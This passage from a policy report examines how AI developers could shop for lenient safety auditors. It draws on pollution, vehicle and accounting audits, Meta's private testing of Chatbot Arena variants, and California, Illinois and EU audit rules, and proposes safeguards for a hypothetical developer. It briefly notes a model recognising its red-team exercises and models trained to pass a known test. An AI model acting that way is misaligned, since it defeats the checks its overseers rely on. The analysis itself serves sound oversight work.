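The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit by an auditor that the plant chooses and pays. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audit results were unreliable.

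The sample was all 473 eligible plants around the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditor's readings, a procedure that Duflo and colleagues call a backcheck.
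- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the backchecks.

The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the experiment, the engineers also backchecked some of those plants. For fine dust from boilers, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but 59% of the backchecks were over it. Auditors put 73% of their dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the backchecks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

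The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved. Duflo and colleagues think these plants expected the regulator to receive accurate reports and act on them.

The experiment assigned the new system to plants at random, so it shows that the system caused the improvement. Firms that audited plants under both systems reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one. Incompetence therefore can't have been the main cause of their earlier errors, since they could measure pollution accurately when they had a reason to.

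The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every selected plant got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to earn more for accuracy. This suggests that the extra pay had its own effect, but the timing of the pay was not random. The experiment also can't separate the effect of plants seeking out lenient auditors from that of auditors becoming lenient to keep a client, because the new system removed both opportunities.

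Backchecks are also easier for pollution than for AI. An engineer can take a second sample from the same chimney a few days later and expect a similar reading. If two red teams disagree about Lark, one may have been lenient or the other may have had a better idea.

### Garages that compete to pass cars

Many governments license private garages to test vehicle emissions. A driver usually wants a pass more than an accurate result, so a garage may attract customers by being lenient.

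*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests from New York State, which fixes the price of a test. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. The pass rate averaged 93% and was just under 0.1 percentage points higher for each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, or about one more pass for every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

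This study was observational, so neighbourhoods with many garages might differ in other ways. Bennett and colleagues checked this with garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles and so have no customers to lose. These garages did not become more lenient when more garages were nearby. The effect was also larger for cars whose results are easier to manipulate. Competition is therefore the most likely explanation, though the effect is small.

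Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may test cars in each area and added a competitor in 13 areas. Using data from over 15 million inspections, Barahona and colleagues compared results for the same vehicles and companies before and after the change. When a competitor entered, the chance of passing the whole inspection at existing companies rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose by about 5 points from 90%, so companies rejected only about half as many polluting cars. Air pollution in the affected areas rose by about 20%.

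The effect was strongest in areas that had previously had only one company. Barahona and colleagues argue that this explains the small effect in New York, where nearly every garage already had competitors. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, another crowded market, they found almost no effect there either.

The Chilean study is stronger evidence of causation than the New York one because the government, not the companies, decided when competitors entered. It is still weaker than an experiment because the government mostly added competitors where the number of vehicles was growing, and pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new company opened. A change that comes before its supposed cause usually suggests another cause. Barahona and colleagues reply that companies knew about the new competitor a year ahead and began building a reputation for easy passes before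 it opened. That is plausible, but the pass rates alone can't confirm it.

### Company audits and credit ratings

Accountants call audit shopping "opinion shopping". It is hard to study because nobody can see the opinion a company would have received from the auditor it didn't choose. Researchers have to estimate that opinion from similar companies, then check whether companies' decisions to keep or dismiss an auditor tend to lead to more favourable opinions than the opposite decisions would have.

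*Internal control opinion shopping and audit market competition* (Newton, Persellin and colleagues, 2016) examines auditors' opinions on whether companies had adequate internal controls against accounting errors. The sample covered 11,361 company-years between 2005 and 2011, according to NYSSCPA, an accountants' society in New York. The paper estimates that companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made different decisions about their auditors. Successful opinion shopping happened mainly where many auditors competed for clients. The American Accounting Association, which published the study, points out that shopping can also mean keeping an auditor. A reviewer who looked only for changes of auditor would therefore miss a company that stayed with a lenient one.

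Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, studied partner changes within audit firms in China, where the public can see which partner leads each audit. They found that companies obtained better opinions by influencing the firm's decision to change the partner. This was more likely to succeed when the company was economically important to the firm, as one would expect if auditors soften their findings to keep valuable clients.

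The trade publication CFO reports on a study that included 142 companies that went bankrupt. Of those that had shopped for audit opinions, 45% received a clean one, compared with 19% of the others. The professors who ran the study suggest that new auditors are more open to pressure because they need to keep a client long enough to recover their start-up costs.

None of these accounting studies is an experiment. Their conclusions depend on how well the researchers predicted opinions that auditors never gave, and companies that change auditors may differ from others in ways the predictions leave out. The studies are evidence that companies probably do shop for opinions successfully, but they don't prove that shopping caused the better opinions.

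Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because the company that issues a bond often pays for its rating. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn (2011), who found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that the companies paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within one agency and found that the internal surveillance team judged complex debt more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. These two studies are informative because they hold the company or the agency constant, but neither assigned incentives at random.

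### Selection in AI rankings

The clearest AI example of choosing among results comes from a public chatbot ranking, not a safety audit. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer (Singh and colleagues, 2025, cited in Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*). In simulations by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points.

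A gain of that size doesn't require any mistake or favouritism by the people who run the ranking. If the scores of different variants follow a bell curve, the best of five will on average be 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 about 1.9, and the best of 27 about 2.0. A gain of 50 points from testing 20 variants would therefore fit a standard deviation of about 27 points. With that standard deviation, testing five variants would gain about 31 points on average.

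Some of the gain could be real if the variants differ in quality and the developer releases the one that scored best. The part due to luck in the voting would disappear in a new test. For a dangerous capability, a developer would choose the lowest score instead. Larkfield could test 20 slightly different versions of Lark and report the lowest hacking score, but a customer who tried different prompts might get performance that matches the highest score.

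Dave and colleagues also built a simulation of what might happen if an evaluator depended on developers for revenue. It has six imaginary developers, an evaluator, customers, funders, a regulator and the press, and runs for 40 rounds. To represent a dependent evaluator, they made four changes:

- Developers may submit several versions in each round, for a fee, and publish the best score.
- Paying developers learn much of what a new test will reward before others do.
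- Some developers get extra money from a parent company to spend on submissions.
- The evaluator earns income from the fees and from funders.

The simulation ran 30 times with developers that followed fixed rules and twice with language models making the main decisions. In both runs with language models, the gap between published scores and how well the developers' models served customers grew slightly, by about 0.01 on the simulation's own scale. One developer gained about 8 percentage points of market share while cutting the share of its budget spent on safety by about 2 points. The two kinds of run gave different results on whether the largest developers would become more dominant.

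Dave and colleagues say that two runs can show the direction of an effect but not its size, and even the direction depends heavily on the assumptions. If developers may publish the best of several noisy scores, published scores will tend to rise faster than quality. The researchers also removed the usual delay before scores appear, to make the effect as large as possible. More importantly, none of the four changes allows the evaluator to adjust a score to please a client. The simulation therefore illustrates choosing the best of several results, but provides little evidence about whether an evaluator would become lenient to keep a client.

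AI evaluators work under conditions that could make them lenient. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that many are small and may depend on regular contracts from one company. Some of their staff may come from AI companies and still hold shares they can't yet sell, and others may hope to work at a company they are assessing. Brundage and colleagues add that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. An evaluator may therefore fear losing access as much as losing money, and even a nonprofit that charges nothing may fear losing access. These are reasons for concern, but they aren't evidence that any particular evaluator has softened a finding.

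### Whether reputation keeps auditors strict

An auditor's pass is worth paying for only if other people trust it. Auditors who pass dangerous systems should therefore lose their reputation and then their clients, so a sensible auditor would not risk this for one contract.

The argument that reputation keeps auditors accurate is strongest when the people who choose the auditor want an accurate answer. An investor who pays for a credit rating before buying a bond has reason to avoid a lenient agency. But in New York, drivers chose the garage and preferred those that had passed them before, and in Gujarat, a reputation for leniency could win an auditor more work from plants. Gujarat could also strike off an auditor for filing false reports, and New York revoked 66 garages' inspection licences in 2010. Despite both reputation and penalties, auditors in Gujarat still reported false compliance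 in more than a quarter of readings.

A regulator or an insurer could supply the missing pressure by refusing to accept reports from lenient auditors. But it would first have to identify them, and doing so from past verdicts is slow. Suppose, as before, that 20% of models are unsafe, and that a strict firm passes 5% of the unsafe models while a lenient firm passes 20%. Even if every unsafe model that passed caused a visible disaster, the lenient firm would have a 34% chance of seeing no disasters among 20 models it passed, compared with 76% for the strict firm. Most dangerous capabilities would not come to light so reliably, and few firms have audited anything like 20 frontier models.

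Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while also auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. Andersen lost its reputation and collapsed after the scandal, but the threat of this hadn't prevented the failure, perhaps because the firm was sure of its fees and might never have been exposed.

Reputation may work better when somebody checks the auditors' work. Duflo and colleagues found tentative evidence that auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system. But the same audit firms reported honestly at some plants and falsely at others in the same year, so an auditor's good record with one client doesn't guarantee good work for the next.

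### Good reasons to change auditor

A developer may change auditors for reasons other than audit shopping. Larkfield might want a hacking specialist to replace a firm that mostly tests for biological risks. It might also refuse to give Lark's files to a firm with poor security, or switch to a firm that does the same work for less money.

A safe model can also fail an audit through bad luck. Red-teamers with method A's error rates fail one safe model in ten, perhaps because they mistake a harmless partial success for an intrusion. A developer who believes this has happened can reasonably ask for a second opinion. If the second firm passes Lark and Larkfield discloses both results, the reviewer can be about 88% confident that Lark is safe. That is well below the target for Lark's case, but Larkfield has been honest and the reviewer can ask the two firms why they disagreed.

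*Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) gives evidence that a search for a better opinion can be legitimate. Using US data from 2000 to 2017, it examines companies that avoided a "going concern" opinion, a warning that a company may not survive, by moving between offices of the same audit firm. These successful moves were more common among companies at low risk of bankruptcy. The companies tended to choose offices that gave few false warnings, and their later earnings figures were of higher quality than those of companies whose moves failed. The study concludes that the moves were generally not opportunistic.

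A firm that passed 99% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones would raise fewer false alarms than method A and give slightly stronger evidence. Larkfield's preference for such a firm should not worry the reviewer, as long as someone has measured both rates. If nobody has, a firm said to raise fewer false alarms may just be more lenient, passing more unsafe models as well.

The reviewer can also ask when Larkfield gave its reason. A security concern is more believable if Larkfield raised it before the first auditor found anything.

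### Signs of audit shopping

Shopping for a favourable result sometimes leaves evidence in the data. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that the number of vehicle emissions results dropped sharply at the threshold for failing. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* found that after companies changed auditor, they more often revised accounting estimates in ways that raised their reported income. Companies that did this were also more likely to have to correct their accounts later.

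A reviewer of AI safety cases can look for similar patterns, most of which can also have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Evidence from other fields or AI rankings | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The developer dismisses an auditor late in the work | Newton and colleagues found shopping more likely after late dismissals | The auditor missed deadlines or lacked staff |
| Many results fall just on the passing side of a threshold | Dust readings in Gujarat; emissions results studied by Pierce and Snyder | Developers adjusted their systems to meet the threshold |
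| The fee or schedule is too small for the work described | Plants under Gujarat's old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, against 45,000 under the new one | The auditor has automated part of the work |
| A new auditor accepts assumptions that the old one rejected | Changes in accounting estimates after companies changed auditor | The old auditor was too cautious |
| The developer provides much of the auditor's income | Chen and colleagues found that important clients shopped more successfully | Few auditors have the necessary skills |
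| The report omits some versions, test runs or earlier auditors | The 27 variants that Meta tested privately | Some runs crashed, or tested a different claim |

Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant in Gujarat cost about 40,000 rupees. Many of the auditors who charged less probably never took all the readings they reported. An AI auditor who charges for three days of work but reports three weeks of red-teaming should raise the same suspicion.

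A reviewer with only one safety case can't look for clusters of results near a threshold, since that takes results from many developers. A regulator who received every report could look for them, and could also see whether one auditor passed far more models than its competitors. The regulator would then have to check whether that auditor was lenient or had safer clients.

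## Rules that keep developers from choosing weaker audits

A reviewer who suspects audit shopping in a single case can do little except ask questions. Rules that apply to every developer can do more because they remove some choices before anyone knows which would be convenient. These rules can cover the whole engagement, from the developer's description of the test to penalties for an auditor who conducts it badly. Each rule blocks only one way of getting a weak audit.

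### Fixing the test in advance

Larkfield could register its claim, method and pass mark with the reviewer before it tests Lark, so that it can't later redefine what counts as a failure. Medical researchers register trials for the same reason. Registration costs little money, but it makes testing somewhat less flexible, because a team that finds a better test halfway through has to justify the change.

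Registering the method in advance would stop Larkfield from replacing one that Lark had just failed, but the engineers could still try Lark informally on five suites and then register the one it passed. The register should therefore include every earlier run on the same claim, though an outsider would need Larkfield's testing logs to check that the list was complete.

A minimum standard deals with the engineers' trick more directly by excluding weak methods whatever their results. If the reviewer accepted only methods with a false-pass rate of 2.5% or less, Larkfield could register the automated suite but couldn't rely on it alone. This takes considerable work, because someone has to build models with planted problems and measure the rates. Developers could also tune a method to catch those models and nothing else, so the evaluators would have to keep the models secret and replace them regularly.

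If regulators write the minimum as a list of activities, such as two weeks of red-teaming, a red team could meet it with little effort. Regulators may still prefer a list because it is much easier to check, but there is no agreement on what it should include. UK AISI describes which measures evaluators should prioritise when money, people and time are short as an open question.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

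If someone other than the developer assigns the auditor, the developer can't pick a firm for its leniency. This is the main advantage of the random assignment that researchers tried in Gujarat. Random assignment also works when the developer knows its own model's weaknesses, a problem that disclosure rules can't deal with.

An assigned firm may have poor security, a conflict of interest or the wrong skills, so a developer needs some right to object. But the developer could use that right to remove strict firms, making a weaker audit more likely. Suppose again that one of five firms passes 21% of unsafe models and the other four pass 1% each. The table shows what happens if Larkfield may strike out strict firms before a random draw, assuming a 20% chance before the audit that Lark is unsafe.

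| Firms Larkfield may strike out | Average false-pass rate | Doubt after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 6% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 21% | 5.5% |

One objection does little harm. Four let Larkfield choose the auditor.

A new draw each year would also rotate the auditors. Charnock and colleagues recommend rotation for embedded evaluators because it can reduce familiarity and the risk of capture over repeated engagements. But each new team has to learn the company's systems from the beginning and may miss things that last year's team would have noticed.

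Banning fees that depend on an audit's result removes the most obvious incentive to favor the client, but an auditor on a flat fee still has a reason to please a client who could hire it again next year. A pooled fund would go further, because no auditor would depend on a single client for its income. Koivula and Tlaie want frontier companies to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members and providing the first capital.

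An auditor who annoyed several of the Forum's members might still worry about a fund those members controlled. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting money, allocating it and selecting qualified organisations as separate matters. The separation is important because a fund alone doesn't change who selects the auditor. If Larkfield paid into a pool but still chose the firm, it could choose the lenient one, and the doubt after a pass would still be 5.5%.

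Cost needn't be a serious obstacle for large developers. The top estimate for an AAL-1 audit is $600,000, which is 0.12% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. Smaller developers would find it harder to pay, which is an argument for basing their fees on revenue.

Some evaluators, such as METR, accept no payment for their risk assessments. METR is funded by donations and commits to disclosing any conflicts of interest it can't remove. It does accept access and tokens from the companies it assesses, so it still partly depends on them. Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture, by contrast, is paid.

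### Standard terms of access

A developer that can't choose its auditor may still control the auditor's working conditions. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their access or receiving legal threats, which has led to calls for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish good-faith testing.

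Charnock and colleagues want contracts to cover access rights, the handling of sensitive information, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection. If every contract had the same terms for these, Larkfield couldn't offer one firm four days of access and another four weeks to see whether the first would accept the worse deal.

AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, is an attempt to set such terms. It covers access, independence and transparency, and evaluators can cite its figure of 20 business days. SecureBio's four days with Astra fell short of that figure, but the standard couldn't prevent this because an evaluator who insists on 20 days may lose the engagement. If all evaluators or a regulator insisted on 20 days, developers couldn't find an evaluator willing to do the work in four.

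Standard terms have drawbacks too. Wider access increases the risk of leaks, and Charnock and colleagues admit that it may be hard to anticipate every form of access an evaluator will need. A developer could also satisfy a 20-day rule while limiting requests so tightly that the evaluators spent most of the time waiting. A good contract would therefore specify both how much time the evaluators get and what they must be able to do in it.

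### Disclosing, rechecking and disciplining

A developer that must disclose every audit engagement can't commission five audits and show only the most favorable one. The rule has to cover abandoned engagements too. Otherwise the developer could end an audit as soon as the red team seemed close to finding a serious problem, then truthfully say that no report existed.

A developer could also commission a trial audit through its lawyers and claim that the findings were confidential. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, recommends reviewing the role of legal privilege in audits, though it doesn't suggest hiding bad results. Requiring auditors to register engagements as well would help, because an engagement reported by only one side would stand out.

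The strongest argument against full disclosure is that it could discourage testing. If every alarming result became public, a cautious legal department might tell engineers to run fewer experiments. A reasonable compromise is to disclose everything to the reviewer but not everything to the public, and to count a run only if it bears on a registered claim and uses a version the developer might release.

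Rechecking audits might reveal a soft auditor, which disclosure doesn't do. The Gujarat researchers repeated 20% of readings, which suits a market where auditors take thousands of them. Suppose that repeating an AI audit exposes a softened finding half the time. If an overseer rechecks one audit in five, each softened finding has a 10% chance of exposure. An auditor who softened a finding in each of 50 audits would have a 99.5% chance of being caught, but one who did so in five audits would have only a 41% chance. Rechecking all five would raise that to 97%. Frontier AI has few, important audits, so an overseer should recheck a much larger share than in Gujarat, even though this could nearly double the cost.

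Someone must then be able to act on what the rechecks find. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed a European body that would vet and approve outside evaluators and periodically review their fitness. The body would also audit the methods and results of evaluations, including those run by developers and by the EU's AI Office. For auditors' conduct, the proposal takes up the idea of a board modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron collapsed and which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States.

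An overseer of auditors can inspect their work and catch weak audits before a disaster damages the auditors' reputations. It needs staff as skilled as the auditors, and they will be hard to hire. It may also hesitate to bar one of only four competent firms. A suspension limited to the kind of claim the firm got wrong would be easier to impose.

### California's registered and designated auditors

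California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors whom the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the recognition criteria and the procedures for withdrawing recognition.

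The law doesn't prescribe a method. Applicants submit the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use, and the agency considers whether they have the expertise to assess risks and choose suitable methods. This lets an IVO adopt a better technique without waiting for the legislature. But two IVOs could also examine the same claim with very different false-pass rates, and Larkfield could hire either one.

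A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version of the law, under which a new commission would have published minimum standards for compliance and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded the law's requirements. The enacted law includes neither the commission nor the two levels of standards. It requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards "to the extent practicable" to promote consistency and comparability. Audits could become comparable if the agency demands error rates from applicants, but the law does not require it to.

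An IVO may accept reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but not payment terms that depend on the outcome. It must also have no operational or management dependence on that company. The agency has to consider withdrawing recognition for conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports, poor records, weak cybersecurity and conduct that calls an IVO's integrity or competence into question. These powers are useful only if someone detects the misconduct, and the law doesn't require anyone to repeat an IVO's tests.

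SB 813 also lets developers reuse a report prepared for "substantially similar requirements" if it satisfies the law's own requirements. Reuse avoids paying twice for the same audit, and the condition is sensible. But the law's requirements are mostly about auditors and procedures, so an old report could meet them while justifying less confidence in the claim than a new one.

The law does not require anyone to hire an IVO. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Developers still have a reason to get an audit, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's use of a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. Since simply having had the audit gives developers this advantage, they could be drawn to the cheapest and least intrusive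 IVO. A court could correct for this by asking what the auditor found and how thoroughly it looked.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. It applies to audits of the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law, so it may not cover a stand-alone test of what a model can do. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law after 1 January 2029 without joining a public registry. Registration involves no examination, and the registry must state that a listing isn't an endorsement.

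Auditors must file an operating procedure that explains the basis for any claims they make about the "accuracy, reliability, or validity" of their methods. A measured false-pass rate would belong in that explanation. But auditors who make no such claims don't have to explain anything, and those who make them can redact trade secrets.

The law also restricts whom an auditor may assess and employ:

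- Auditors may not have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, although reasonable fees don't count as one.
- They may not audit systems or controls that they materially designed or operated.
- They may not assign someone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client in a position materially involved in the subject of the audit.
- The people doing the audit may not look for a job with the client until it is over.

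An earlier draft would have barred auditors from working for the client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version lets them take a job with the client the day after the audit ends, so an auditor who hopes to be hired still has a reason to be lenient.

The report goes to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. The report must describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access. That would greatly help a reviewer who received the report, because Larkfield couldn't pass off four days of work as a full audit. The auditor must also keep the documents behind its results for at least ten years, so the results can be rechecked later.

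People can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the registry after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem. Licensed accountants may instead follow their own profession's rules on reporting and independence, and their licensing board investigates complaints about them. This option increases the supply of auditors, and accountants have long experience with independence rules, but those rules include little about how to elicit a hidden capability.

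### Illinois and the European Union

Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require a yearly independent audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ operations. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

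Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience with people who understand frontier safety. It must see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The law doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, and no official approves the choice.

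The audit is also limited to compliance. Developers must write and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether they have substantially complied with this and related duties. The developer still decides how the framework measures dangerous capabilities. If Larkfield's framework called for short automated exercises, an independent auditor could truthfully confirm that Larkfield had run them, even though they are a weak test.

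Developers may restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying to protect secrets. Some restriction is reasonable, but Charnock and colleagues warn that excessive control over notes and records can undermine an assessment's independence or credibility. An overseer would also struggle to recheck an audit if its working papers had never left the developer's building.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Cooley's guide says that the state receives the unredacted report, but under the statute, officials who ask for the report receive the redacted version. They might therefore be unable to tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing detail, although the developer must describe and justify what it removed. Because the duty to publish begins when the developer receives the report, it doesn't clearly cover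 an audit that the developer ended early.

A company that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue. A developer who expected a bad audit to delay a profitable model might decide to pay the penalty and skip the audit. Cooley lists advantages of audits for developers, such as finding weaknesses before they lead to enforcement, but it also mentions developers' worry that an audit report may guide regulators or become evidence in a lawsuit. That worry is legitimate, and it gives companies another reason to prefer an auditor who writes little down.

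SB 315 lets a developer comply by following a federal law or guidance document that Illinois has designated, provided the federal rules require independent audits that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. The state compares two sets of requirements, much as the FAA does when it approves an equivalent level of safety. It doesn't compare how often each kind of audit misses a problem, so a federal audit could qualify and still detect less than an Illinois audit.

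The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) is closer to the choice that Larkfield faces, because it deals with evaluations of models. Developers who sign it agree to find and appoint qualified independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risks. They can go without these evaluators if a model is at least as safe as another that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

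The Code also welcomes alternative techniques that demonstrate equal or better safety outcomes. Comparing outcomes is a better test than comparing paperwork, but outcomes are hard to demonstrate in advance, and the Code doesn't define a margin or an error rate. The exception for a failed search also has a weakness, because a developer could make its search fail by offering poor terms.

| Rules | Must developers have an audit or outside evaluation? | Who picks the auditor? | When is a substitute acceptable? |
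|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California | No | The developer | A similar report also meets the law's own requirements |
| AB 1405, California | No | The client, from a registry | Accountants follow their profession's rules |
| SB 315, Illinois | Yes, yearly from 2028 | The developer | Designated federal rules require equivalent or stricter audits |
| EU Code | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | The developer | Another technique shows equal or better outcomes |

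All four let the company choose its auditor. Their independence rules target bribery and obvious conflicts of interest, and probably make both less likely. They do much less to stop a developer with no ties to any auditor from choosing the one it knows is easiest to satisfy.

### Voluntary agreements and control of publication

Developers have also accepted some outside scrutiny without a law requiring it. The Associated Press reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 that calls for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a signatory could hire a lenient auditor without breaking any rule.

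Individual contracts can be more demanding. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire bring in four organisations with different skills, which are less likely to all miss the same problem than four red teams would be. The arrangement also reduces the risk that one weak evaluator misses something. But OpenAI chose all four, negotiated the terms, and remains free to choose different evaluators next time.

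The companies differ most in who controls publication. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas METR is to publish its own risk assessments of Anthropic. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

Developers have good reasons to see a report before publication, since it could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Giving Larkfield the right to block a single unfavourable report would not make a published pass less reliable, as long as Larkfield could not then commission another report. If it could, it would be able to disclose only the best result.

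Evaluators may also soften a draft because they expect an objection, and nobody outside would know. A fairer contract would remove Larkfield's veto. Larkfield could request redactions for listed reasons, such as security, but not changes to the conclusions. The evaluator could say publicly that something was missing, and an official or other trusted reviewer would see the full text.

### Whether every auditor should use the same method

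Prescribing one evaluation method for all developers would be the simplest way to stop them from choosing weak ones, and it would make results easier to compare, but there are three serious objections to it.

Requiring every developer to use the same method would give every audit the same blind spot. If each of several methods missed 5% of unsafe models, auditors would miss 5% on average in any one year, whether they all used one method or different ones. But a model that the required method missed would pass every year. If the method changed each year instead, three methods with independent errors would all miss an unsafe model only about once in 8,000 cases. Developers would also learn what the required method tested, and might train their models to pass it without intending to cheat.

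Qualified auditors are also scarce. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites surveys which found that auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections, and that the work is concentrated in well-resourced places. If only three firms can do a job and one has a conflict of interest, random assignment can only choose between the other two. Scarcity is a good reason to introduce assignment gradually and to let government institutes fill gaps. It is a weaker reason to let developers choose their auditors, because a shortage makes access to clients more valuable to each auditor, who is then less willing to risk losing it.

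The third objection is that auditors need to change methods as they learn. A red team that notices Lark recognising its exercises should build different ones, but a prescribed procedure might forbid this. Even the European taskforce proposal, which calls for published standards, would have the taskforce identify evaluations for which standards don't improve safety.

These objections are reasons to let auditors vary the method, not to let developers choose it. A regulator can keep several methods in use and choose among them at random.

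A popular compromise is to fix the confidence that a claim needs and let the developer reach it by any method, as equal assurance requires. This would reward anyone who invented a cheaper test of the same quality. Suppose five methods qualify for Lark's capability claim, and each passes 90% of safe models and 2.5% of unsafe ones. A pass from any of them would raise the reviewer's confidence from 80% to the target of 99.3%.

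Suppose Larkfield can try all five methods privately and submit one pass, and that the methods' errors are independent. An unsafe model would get at least one pass 11.9% of the time, and a safe model almost always would. A reviewer who sees the pass should then be only 97.1% confident that the model is safe. To keep that confidence at 99.3%, each method would need a false-pass rate of about 0.6%, roughly a quarter of the original limit.

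Larkfield might not even have to run the tests. If each of the five methods missed a different 2.5% of unsafe models, and the engineers knew Lark well enough to predict which method would miss it, the chance of a false pass would be 12.5%, and they would have no failed audits to disclose. So the compromise fails if the developer makes the final choice after getting to know the model. It works much better if the developer can propose methods for approval, anyone can challenge them, and somebody else picks from the approved list.

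Setting only a required confidence level also depends on error rates that nobody has yet measured well. Until evaluators have those rates, a regulator who takes this approach will mostly be comparing how optimistic developers are. For now, it is probably wise to require a minimum list of activities as well, despite the risk that people will treat completing the list as enough.

### A rule for Larkfield

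In the invented case, the reviewer's rule for the capability claim is that a method qualifies if a pass is at least 35.5 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. Raising confidence from 80% to 99.3% requires that ratio.

1. Larkfield registers the claim, the version of Lark, the pass mark and every earlier run that bears on the claim.
2. It may propose any method or combination. Independent evaluators measure the error rates on planted models that Larkfield hasn't seen, and the reviewer uses the cautious end of the range for the false-pass rate.
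3. The reviewer draws a method and a firm at random from those that qualify. Larkfield may strike out one firm, and must give its reason before the draw.
4. Larkfield pays a fixed fee into an account that the reviewer controls. The firm gets the money whatever it finds, even if Larkfield ends the audit early.
5. The contract gives the firm at least 20 business days, permission to retrain Lark and add tools, and the right to publish its conclusions. Larkfield can request redactions for security, but the reviewer sees everything.
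6. The firm may add tests and must record why. An extra test can turn a pass into a fail but can't replace a registered test that Lark failed.
7. An abandoned audit counts as a fail unless Larkfield recorded a good reason before the firm had any results.
8. After the report arrives, the reviewer tosses a coin to decide whether a second firm repeats the work. A firm that misreports what it did leaves the draw.

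Larkfield proposes its automated suite, but the reviewer rejects it because a safe model is only 9.9 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. Expert red-teaming, with a ratio of 18, doesn't qualify either.

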